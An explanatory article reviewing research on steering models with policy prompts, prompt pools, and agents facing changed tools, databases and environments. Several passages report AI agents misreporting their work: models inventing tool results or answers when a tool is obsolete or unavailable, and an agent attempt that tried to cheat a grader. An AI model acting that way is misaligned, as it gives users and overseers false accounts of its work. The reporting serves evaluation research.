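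Speed may be easier to improve than accuracy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compress its reasoning about a policy into ten internal tokens instead of writing it out. The model averaged 84.5 per cent accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a similar model that reasons in text.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends short policies. The models can handle around 10,000 tokens, but 400 to 600 seemed to work best in early testing, and each additional policy in the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The guide advises writers to define key terms, avoid words like "generally", specify which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and include four to six examples close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

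### When the rules interact

Real policies have exceptions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked models to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. The policies have three levels. At the lowest level, the model can judge each rule separately. The middle level adds rules that waive or tighten other rules. At the top level, the researchers rewrote the policies in an invented vocabulary, so the model has to learn the concepts from the prompt.

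| Exactly right answers | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

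These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake among 30 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0 per cent for 16 rules and 35.3 per cent for 29 rules would both mean that it judges about 96 per cent of individual rules correctly. Its drop between the first two levels could therefore come entirely from the number of rules. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the same calculation gives a fall from 94 to 87 per cent, so the interactions themselves seem to cause errors.

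Judging one rule at a time nearly removed that trouble, though the researchers had already grouped each rule with the exceptions that affect it. Someone writing a policy prompt can likewise state each exception next to the rule it modifies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest also helped. On a more lenient score, it added 5.5 points on interacting rules and 14.5 points on invented vocabulary, but changed little on separate rules.

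The invented vocabulary is harder than most changes in practice, since a company that revises its refund policy still calls a refund a refund.

### Does the verdict change with the policy?

A model can score well on a policy test without using the policy if its default judgments about what is unsafe usually match the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by showing models the same image under different policies. For example, a photo with nudity might be acceptable under a medical education policy but not under a family one. The test pairs 265 images with an average of about 7.5 policy prompts each, and 262 of the images are acceptable under some prompts but not others.

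Song and colleagues scored models on whether their verdicts changed when they should. Out of 100, Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety classifier, scored 1.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an older 3-billion-parameter model, had a respectable F1 score of 61.0 but scored only 2.4 on changed verdicts, and its accuracy was about 51 per cent, close to chance.

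The researchers then trained their own models on pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that permits it. If s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", q⁺ the blocking prompt and q⁻ the permitting one, part of the training penalty is

max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

where m is the gap the trainer wants. Suppose m is 1 and the model scores 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the permitting one. The penalty is then 0.8, even though 2.0 might be the right score for the first prompt. The model can only reduce the penalty by responding to the difference between the policies.

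This training used fewer than 10,000 examples and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.8 to 72.1 on changed verdicts. The model's overall accuracy was 86.3 per cent on the family of policies it had trained on but 69.9 per cent on new ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3 per cent on the new policies without this training, so a stronger general model may be a better choice than a small specialised one for unfamiliar rules.

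### Training once to follow rules supplied later

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to chatbots that answer users directly. One set of safety rules can't fit every customer. A game studio may want violent scenes with blood but no severed limbs, while a publisher in a Muslim-majority region may want stories without alcohol. Retraining the model for each customer would cost too much, so the researchers trained one model to follow whatever safety rules appear in its system prompt.

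The first attempt used prompting alone. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the score was made negative if the answer broke the rules. A refusal scored zero. For GPT-4o mini, adding the rules to the prompt lowered the average from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five worked examples lowered it to 0.222. For Llama 3.1 8B, examples helped a little, but the gains levelled off at around 15 examples.

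To train the model, the researchers generated 122,000 cases, each with a set of rules, a request, a better answer and a worse one. The scoring penalized disallowed content most, failure to address the request less, and risky content that the rules allowed only slightly. It therefore favored answers that addressed a request with allowed risky content over answers that failed to address it.

This raised the Llama model's score to 0.408, from 0.217 with five examples in the prompt. On rules about three kinds of risk that the researchers had excluded from training (weapons, drugs and sexual content), the score rose from 0.141 to 0.293. The model became more useful but more error-prone, as the share of helpful answers that broke the rules rose from 1.8 to 5.2 per cent on risks included in training and from 3.0 to 8.0 per cent on the three excluded risks. General ability fell by less than one point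 on average.

After this one weight update, each new customer needs only a new paragraph of rules. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues recommend that the model's provider review every set of rules before using it and never let ordinary users write their own.

### A pool of learned prompts

Some changes are easier to show than to state, and then a developer can learn the prompt from examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, did this for an image model that had to learn one group of categories after another. They kept the model frozen and trained a pool of soft prompts, each with its own key, a vector that the system uses to look the prompt up. For every image, the system does the following:

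1. It runs the frozen model once to get a vector that summarises the image.
2. It finds the keys closest to that vector.
3. It puts the prompts that belong to those keys in front of the image's tokens and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the chosen prompts to improve the answer and moves their keys closer to the image's vector. Nobody has to label each image with its task. In one set-up, the pool held ten prompts of five vectors each, with 768 numbers per vector. With the ten keys, that makes 46,080 numbers, or 0.05 per cent of the model's size.

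On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, the pool reached 83.83 per cent accuracy. Training all the weights on one group of categories after another reached only 33.61 per cent, because of catastrophic forgetting. Training them on all the categories at once reached 90.85 per cent. On a mixture of five quite different image collections, the pool reached 81.14 per cent, but a single prompt trained on each collection in turn reached 51.96 per cent, so a learned prompt can also forget.

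Later researchers tried to protect the prompts better. *DualPrompt* (2022) uses one prompt shared by all tasks and a separate prompt for each. As *PROL* (2025) explains, methods use separate prompts because a prompt in a shared pool that suits one task may change during the next. But adding prompts for every task makes the system larger and slower. *Prompt Pool based Class-Incremental Continual Learning for Dialog State Tracking* (2023) applied a prompt pool to a frozen language model that tracks what a user wants in a conversation.

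Selection may also tailor prompts to each input less than it appears to. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) compared the prompts that four earlier methods produced for different images and found that each method's prompts were almost identical across images, even with larger pools, so each method was in effect using one prompt for everything.

These methods also depend heavily on what the model learned before it was frozen. Tang, Peng and Zheng (2023), in *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining*, tested the same pool method on CIFAR-100 with different pre-training. It averaged 88.64 per cent after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a very large and varied image collection, and 82.51 per cent after pre-training on a collection with 200 categories. When the model had seen only half of CIFAR-100's own categories before it was frozen, the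 average was 36.55 per cent. The method kept its performance on that half but did badly on the new categories.

The last of these tests used a smaller network, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the same frozen network reached 66.68 per cent with a method from Tang and colleagues that generates a prompt for each image and stores statistics about old categories. Part of the failure therefore came from how the pool method chose its prompts and trained its final classifier, and the rest from missing knowledge.

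*Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2024) similarly argues that freezing a pre-trained model works well for mainstream data, but that the weights need updating for data that rarely appear in pre-training.

### Five conditions

Together, these experiments suggest that a small set of prompts is enough when all of the following conditions hold. The conditions are a practical judgement, and nobody has proved them sufficient.

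1. **Someone can state the change in words.** A limit, a date or a definition qualifies. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, compare instructions to a model with contracts, which can never cover every situation. A rule against "harmful bias", for instance, depends on what counts as harmful in each context. Their argument applies to the rewards used in training as well, so retraining doesn't escape the problem. But thousands of labelled cases can convey distinctions that nobody manages to phrase, which may be why large trained classifiers still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

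2. **The model already has the skill.** The fall from 88.64 to 36.55 per cent shows how badly a prompt method can do on unfamiliar material. Modern language models have seen far more than those image models, so the risk is greatest with rare formats, internal codes and long chains of actions. If several carefully written prompts all score close to zero, more rewording is unlikely to help.

3. **The model's training included following this kind of text.** Extra training raised gpt-oss-120b by nearly 14 points when it had several policies to follow. It generalises only so far, though. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training of a small safety model raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same collection of policies, with only minor gains on two other tests.

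4. **The environments are few, and the system can tell them apart.** Each extra policy in a prompt costs some accuracy, and a single shared prompt did about 29 points worse than a pool on the five image collections. Where a database field identifies the environment, ordinary code can choose the prompt, and c in the formula above is close to 1.

5. **Someone can check the results.** An explanation from the model isn't a sufficient check, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented content that doesn't match the policy. The check needs cases with known answers. As the theorem on prompt length suggests, it needs fewer of them for a handful of prompts that people wrote in advance than for an automatic search.

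### Back to the refund assistant

The new refund limit meets all five conditions, though the checking needs some thought. The change is one number, the assistant can already compare amounts, and commercial chat models have been trained extensively to follow system prompts.

The paired design that Song and colleagues used for images works here too. The shop can run each test request twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. A $150 refund should be approved under the old prompt and referred to a manager under the new one, while $90 should stay approved and $250 should stay referred. Testing only $90 and $250 would not show whether the model follows the new limit, because the old limit gives the same answers. If the model handles 300 varied requests between $120 and $200 without an error, the shop can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate on such requests is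 below 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That assumes the test requests resemble real ones, including those from customers who argue.

Suppose the shop then opens in Germany and Japan, each with its own limit, currency and return period. Three short prompts should work better than one long prompt with a section for each country. The order record contains the country, so the shop's software can pick the prompt without calling the model. If the shop expanded to 60 countries, people would struggle to keep the prompts consistent, so it would be better to store the rules in a database and retrieve the relevant entry, as *Align on the Fly* does.

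The kettle and the renamed database field are just as simple, as long as somebody remembers to edit the prompt. The new performance target is easy to state but slow to check, because the shop must wait seven days to see whether a customer writes again. The shop could give the new prompt to half its customers at first and compare the two groups after a few weeks.

Goodwill refunds are harder. Experienced staff sometimes pay more than the limit to a loyal customer whose order has gone wrong twice, but they may not be able to say exactly when they would do this. Prompting the assistant to "be generous when appropriate" leaves the decision to whatever the model learned in training. The shop could put a few past decisions in the prompt, refer every such case to a person, and record that person's decision. After several hundred decisions, it would have enough data to try training an adapter.

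## What happens when the environment changes and the prompt does not?

The five conditions above are no use if nobody edits the prompt. A supplier may change its software overnight, or the finance director may forget to tell whoever maintains the refund assistant about a change. The assistant then works from a prompt that describes the old arrangements or never mentioned what changed.

### How old text becomes worse than no text

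Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on frozen agents that learn from the results of their own actions as these accumulate in the prompt. Their central idea is that text in a prompt can stop being valid. They define the value of an item c as

ν(c) = E[Q with c in the prompt] − E[Q without c]

where Q is the reward the agent can expect from its next action onwards. The item helps if ν is positive and does harm if it is negative.

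Suppose that in June the shop corrects the refund limit in the policy paragraph but overlooks the sample conversation with the $180 refund. The assistant might handle 90 per cent of requests between $120 and $200 correctly without the sample, but only 60 per cent with it. The sample's value is then −30 points, and the shop would do better to delete it, even without a replacement. Age alone doesn't make the sample invalid, since it would become useful again if the shop restored the $200 limit for Christmas.

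Outdated text in a prompt does harm partly because it removes the reason to check. An assistant with no note about the name of a database field has to look it up and finds the current name, while one with an outdated note uses the old name. The database agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested similarly stopped inspecting the data once their prompts were full of earlier successes.

Old evidence can also outweigh new evidence when there is more of it. Suppose the payment system starts to enforce the new limit, and the prompt contains ten records of $150 refunds that the system accepted before June. Say the system accepts such a refund 95 per cent of the time under the old limit and 5 per cent of the time under the new one. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the old limit by 19, and each rejection divides them by 19. A model that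 started with even odds before the ten records and assumes the limit never changes needs ten rejections to return to even odds. A model that allows a 2 per cent chance of a change before each refund gives the new limit a probability of 29 per cent after one rejection and 89 per cent after two.

A model can recover quickly if it allows for changes in the rules. Run and Ding point out that most theoretical guarantees for learning from context assume that everything in the prompt comes from one stable family of tasks. Training mostly on such prompts does little to teach a model to discount old evidence.

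They list seven ways in which outdated context causes failures. The last column applies each to the kitchen shop.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stale imitation | The agent copies a strategy that used to succeed | It approves $180 because a sample conversation does |
| Context inertia | A long history outweighs recent evidence | Hundreds of old approvals outweigh three rejections |
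| Mode collapse | The agent treats different situations as one familiar one | It applies the domestic return period to German orders |
| Retrieval contamination | The search step fetches similar but invalid records | A search for "kettle return" finds instructions for the old kettle, which customers could post |
| Compression loss | A summary drops the event that revealed the change | The weekly summary omits the one rejected refund |
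| Action-token mismatch | A familiar command now does something else | "Close case" now cancels the order too |
| Over-forgetting | The agent discards information that it needs again later | It deletes the Christmas rules in January |

The remedies conflict, because deleting everything old prevents stale imitation but guarantees over-forgetting. Run and Ding therefore want researchers to test every memory method on one case where the agent should discard old context and another where it should recover it. They also criticise the common test of whether a longer prompt helps, because a longer prompt adds valid and invalid evidence together. A fairer test would compare the full history with recent history only, and with a history cut exactly at the change. The list only classifies failures, so a deployer can't use it to learn which are most common.

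### Breaking one assumption at a time

Often the prompt contains nothing false, and the change breaks something that it never mentioned. Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to produce such cases in large numbers. It works on tasks for terminal agents, which complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. One of these tasks is to count the lines in a set of log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI processes each task in five steps, with GPT-5.5 in every role:

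1. The solver attempts the task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyser reads the attempts and lists what the strategy takes for granted although the instruction doesn't promise it. Agents usually count words in logs with the search command grep, which works here only if the files store text in the usual encoding, UTF-8.
3. A generator proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, and AGNI discards duplicates and impractical ideas. For the logs, the change is to store the same text in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for each ordinary letter.
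4. An implementer builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. The new solution has to pass and the old one has to fail. At least one of eight fresh attempts by the solver must also pass.
5. The analyser reads the fresh attempts. AGNI rejects the task if any attempt passed without adapting to the change, or if any tried to cheat the grader.

The instruction stays the same, so the prompt is as accurate after the environment changes as it was before. Only the habits the model learned in training are now wrong.

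The main test set has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. Singh and colleagues gave each of seven models five attempts at every task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
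| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 |

Success on the original tasks is a poor guide to success after the environment changes. GPT-5.4 mini did better than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. A company that picks a model by its score on a stable test could easily pick the wrong one for a system that changes every month.

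The average also fell on two other sets of terminal tasks, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 points on the second set.

Because AGNI discards harmless changes, the figures measure what happens when a change matters, not how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail. The test set also deliberately mixes plausible changes with far-fetched ones. Because AGNI keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve in both versions, the comparison may favour GPT-5.5. However, the changes weren't specific to that model's strategies. Across the three test sets, between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of attempts encountered the changed component, and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by avoiding it.

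### Noticing, diagnosing, revising

When Singh and colleagues used the instruction to tell the models about the change, this recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from the models not knowing about the change, and a person who had noticed it could have recovered most of the loss by adding one sentence to the prompt.

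Agents that were not told about the change usually still noticed something unusual. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read every attempt and labelled whether the agent recognised that something had changed, found the cause and changed its strategy. GPT-5.5 recognised a change in 80.6 per cent of attempts and Grok 4.20 in 80.0 per cent. But GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts and changed its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok 4.20. After recognising a problem, GPT-5.5 almost always diagnosed it, whereas Grok 4.20 gave up or tried the same thing again in about three cases out of ten.

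Grep looks for the word ERROR as five bytes in a row, which is how UTF-8 stores it. The log files were in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte after each letter, so grep found no matches and returned a count of 0 without an error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 mini got zeros for all three words and doubted them. It used a short Python program to look at the raw bytes, found the marker that identifies UTF-16, decoded the files before counting, and reported 4, 3 and 8, which passed all the tests. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also found the zeros suspicious in one of its attempts, but it kept running grep, took each new zero as confirmation, and reported that the logs contained none of the words.

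More reasoning between steps often helped. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its success rate on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. Kimi K2.6 did best at the medium setting and scored about four points lower at the high one. Persistence also mattered, as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models took less than one more.

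All of this depends on the environment giving some sign of the change. AGNI guarantees one, since the solver has to succeed at least once without being told. The shop has no such guarantee, and as long as the payment system doesn't enforce the new limit, the assistant could not learn of the finance director's memo by reasoning.

### Learning a database that then changes

The terminal agents in these tests start each task afresh, but many deployed agents keep notes or past conversations, which can become outdated. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six series of tasks, each of which lets an agent learn something early that helps it later.

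In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries it used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. Many details of the database are easy to misread. For example, column names are cryptic abbreviations, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. An agent that remembers such facts needs fewer queries on later questions.

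After question 20, the researchers migrate the database without telling the agent. They split a date column in two and delete 30 per cent of its old values. They rename one table and remove some of its rows. For electronics, they add a column with updated prices but leave the old price column in place. An agent that relies on its memory and queries the old column gets an old price without an error.

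Asawa and colleagues report that leading models commonly kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. The researchers don't say how often this happened.

They also compared memory systems. The simplest keeps the whole history in the prompt. With a notepad, the model rewrites a page of notes as it goes. Mem0 extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps one long conversation and shortens it when necessary. The table shows how much each system gained over the same system without memory. Database gains are in points out of 40, and poker gains are in big blinds, the standard unit for bets. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that each system achieved, averaged across all six series.

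| System and model | Database | Poker | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | +13.9 | +58.5 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | +12.9 | −17.0 | 20.2% |
| Whole history, Sonnet 4.6 | +8.5 | +23.2 | 25.4% |
| Whole history, GPT-5.4 | +8.3 | −37.8 | 20.1% |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | +6.4 | +0.2 | 7.8% |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | +3.7 | −201.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | +2.4 | +1.6 | 8.6% |

Keeping the whole history gave the best overall result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the notepad and for ACE, which was also the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run against $18.40 for the whole history with the same model. The conclusion is unclear for Mem0, which gained as much as the whole history did with GPT-5.4 and did considerably better on the database. The notepad plausibly did worse because notes keep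 conclusions and lose the evidence, so a note such as "Prices are in cents" is harder to question than a transcript of the query that showed it.

On the database, every system benefited from its memory over the whole series, including the migration. Most of what the agents had learned was still true, and it helped more than the outdated part hurt.

In poker, by contrast, an agent with notes sometimes did worse than one without. The agent plays 120 hands against three types of opponent, which change without announcement. One calls every bet, so bluffing it is pointless. Another folds unless it has a good hand, so bluffing it works. Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds with a notepad and about 317 with no memory. Outdated notes about a previous opponent are a likely cause, though notes that were wrong from the start would have the same effect. Two of the opponents return later in the series,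 so an agent that erased its notes at every change would lose notes it could reuse.

Agents can also abandon a sound belief too quickly. In a series about furniture sales, an agent predicted demand for a bed frame in New York over five years. After an overall score of 0.945 out of 1 in the previous round, it decided that it had been too optimistic about some products, including this one, and replaced growth with a flat forecast of about 228 a year. It scored 0.936, decided that it had been too pessimistic, and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year. Demand in this series follows growth rates that never change, so the agent was reacting to noise. This corresponds to a model in the refund limit calculation that puts the chance of a change far too high.

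### Weights go out of date too

Retraining may not avoid these problems, because a model also learns from training how the world worked at a certain time, and it may rely on that knowledge even when its current prompt contradicts it.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, to use 12 tools that look up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful tool use, and another by GRPO, in which it was rewarded mainly for correct answers. They trained both copies until they stopped improving. On new questions with the same tools, the supervised copy reached about 82 per cent accuracy and the GRPO copy about 91 per cent, and the researchers then changed the tools.

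In one test, the tool's reply states that the tool is obsolete and names a replacement. The model trained on examples tended to treat this reply as a success, made up a result, and went on with its original plan. The model trained by reinforcement read the reply and switched. The researchers measured this with the score

e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of failed calls to the old tool. One failed call before switching gives 1, two give 0.37 and three give 0.14. The reinforcement-trained model scored above 0.86 and the example-trained one close to zero. The untrained model had been good at this. In one such test it scored between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the tool, and 200 steps of supervised training reduced that to between 0.09 and 0.19.

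Another test resembles the case of the shop's refund limit. During training, one tool multiplied the price by 0.5. The researchers then changed the factor to 0.1 and updated the tool's description in the prompt. The model trained on examples used the old factor more often than the one trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept the name of the adult-ticket tool but rewrote its description to forbid its use, accuracy dropped from 82 to 41 per cent after supervised training and from 91 to 64 per cent after GRPO.

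Lv and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the supervised examples the tools always work, so a model can predict the next step well without reading the tools' replies. During GRPO, however, a model that ignores an error loses its reward. This would also explain why the problem grew as training went on.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to prepare a model for a changed environment. When a necessary tool failed permanently and had no substitute, the correct response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The example-trained model answered as if the tool had worked. The reinforcement-trained model typically remarked that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then invented an answer anyway. Its training had contained only solvable problems, so it had never been rewarded for declining. Both models also failed when the researchers reversed the dependency between two tools, although the documentation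 stated the new order.

A shop that trains an adapter on last year's refund conversations could end up with an assistant that follows a corrected prompt less reliably than the original model. The evidence comes from only one small model and one set of tools, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

### Practising on changed environments

If models ignore surprises because their training had none, the obvious fix is to add some to the training data. Lv and colleagues altered 30 per cent of the supervised examples by adding an unexpected reply followed by a sensible reaction, adding a fatal error followed by a refusal, or rewording tool names and descriptions. The accuracy lost in the obsolete-tool test fell from 45.3 to 5.3 per cent of the original score, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent.

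The model seems to have learned how to respond to particular changes more than how to adapt in general. With only the refusal examples, it refused correctly 99.2 per cent of the time but lost 36.5 per cent of its accuracy when a tool became obsolete. With only the unexpected replies, it handled obsolete tools well but almost never refused. A developer would therefore have to foresee the kinds of change that will occur.

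AGNI is meant to avoid that by deriving its changes from what agents rely on. Singh and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B and tested the model on unseen tasks. Each training set had 8,000 tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO on original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO on 4,000 original tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
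| GRPO on 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| ECHO, another training method, on original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO training greatly improved the model on the original tasks but barely improved it on the changed ones, so the adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Replacing half the tasks with changed versions more than doubled success after a change and hardly reduced success on the originals. ECHO came close to the same success rate after a change without any changed environments, so a better training method may help about as much as better training data. Singh and colleagues did not report results for the two combined.

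The model trained on both versions also did better on changed tasks when given a standing instruction to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Its success rate rose from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent with no further training, and to 37.9 per cent when it was trained with the instruction from the start. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added at most one percentage point, and one of them lowered the success rate to 25.1 per cent.

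Such an instruction doesn't name any change, so it can't go out of date as a refund limit can. But it raised a frozen model's score by only about three points, and the best model in the experiment still failed on about six changed tasks in ten. Training on both versions of each task also brought only a small absolute gain on the harder set of terminal tasks, where the success rate after a change rose from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

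## Why do models ignore or misapply a correct prompt?

Suppose the kitchen shop has edited its prompt correctly. The policy paragraph gives the $120 limit, the sample conversations respect it, and the assistant keeps no old notes. The assistant may still approve a $150 refund, and more information won't help, because the right information was already in the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how reliably prompts work. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar standing instructions. Some report that a well-designed system prompt makes a model more accurate, while others find no measurable effect. Some recommend longer, more specific prompts, and others recommend shorter ones. US and EU policy documents already treat system prompts as a guide to how a model will behave, and Neumann and colleagues warn that this can create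 a "false sense of control". They sorted the claims but didn't compare effect sizes, so the review doesn't settle who is right. Researchers probably disagree partly because prompts fail for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Old habits and new documentation

Software libraries are useful for studying learned habits because their functions change after a model's training ends, the new documentation is exact, and a computer can check the result. The model has seen many programs that call a function the old way, but the prompt describes the new way only once. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the old programs set the starting odds, and the documentation has to overturn them, possibly several times in one program. If the new usage matters at five points and the model gets each right independently with a probability of 0.9, the whole program is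 right only 59 per cent of the time.

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) contains 161 invented changes to 54 Python functions, such as a new option that reverses the order of a sort, and 670 programming tasks written for the changed functions. A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the changed function and failed them with the old one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in five attempts.

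| Model | No information | Documentation in the prompt | Adapter trained on the documentation | Adapter trained on worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 71.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 57.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, 7B | 6.4 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1, 6.7B | 5.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 7.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 37.6 |

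The two large models used the documentation well, but the small ones mostly didn't. For the small models, training on a few worked examples worked better than the prompt, but it often damaged other abilities. CodeLlama's first-attempt success on unrelated programming problems fell from 39.8 to 17.0 per cent, although the older DeepSeek model lost nothing. The scores understate how well the large models did. With the documentation, GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 83 per cent of the tasks, but for 26 per cent of the tasks the correct program didn't need the change.

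Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with real changes in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, which tested 11 older models on 270 updates that popular Python libraries had made since December 2023. With only a short description of the change, 74.6 per cent of the programs used the update, and 42.6 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation, 92.9 per cent used the update and 66.4 per cent of those ran, so about 62 per cent of all programs did both. Functions whose parameters had changed were the hardest, and 58 per cent of the programs that adopted them ran. But the figure was only about 64 per cent for entirely new functions, where the models had no old habit to overcome, so much of the trouble seems to lie in using any unfamiliar function correctly.

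Success depends heavily on what the prompt contains. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) took 1,670 tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder had failed three times without help, then supplied different pieces of documentation. The model succeeded on 3.2 per cent of tasks with an explanation of how the function works, 43.0 per cent with its name and parameters, 50.0 per cent with its source code, 67.2 per cent with usage examples and 71.4 per cent with everything together. For functions with changed parameters, adding the parameter list to the examples raised success from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent, probably because an example doesn't make clear what has changed.

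They also trained adapters on one group of functions and tested them on another. With the documentation in the prompt, success rose from 71.3 to 82.8 per cent with ordinary supervised training and to 85.3 per cent with a second method, RAFT. Without the documentation, neither adapter got above 2.3 per cent. The adapters taught the model to use documentation, a skill that should still help when the next function changes.

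Newer models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three scientific libraries, without letting them reason. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on functions that had changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. A description of the required function added 10 to 20 points across the models, but stating which library version the program used added nothing. A version number can help only if the weights keep knowledge of each version separate, and apparently they don't. Letting the models reason raised their scores, but the gap between unchanged and changed functions remained.

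Habits also override instructions outside programming. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often use bullet points when told to avoid them. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes models that pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question even when told to do something else.

Rewording the prompt helps here if the new wording gives exact parameters and an example that runs. Shortening the prompt would usually make things worse. Asking the model to check its program against the documentation also helps. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, this raised the share of programs that ran from 66 to about 74 per cent in Ashik and colleagues' experiment. A stronger model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The model is fairly likely to follow the shop's refund limit, because no training text gives it a habit about this particular shop. It is more likely to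 get a 14-day return period wrong if most of the shops in the training text allow 30 days.

### Too many instructions at once

A model can follow each instruction most of the time and still rarely follow all of them at once, as with the long policies in *SafePyramid*. If it follows each instruction 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, it follows all of 10 instructions 60 per cent of the time and all of 30 only 21 per cent of the time.

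Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this with 15 models and 36 kinds of rule that a program can check. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters and with certain words included. The average share of individual rules that the models obeyed was close to

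72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

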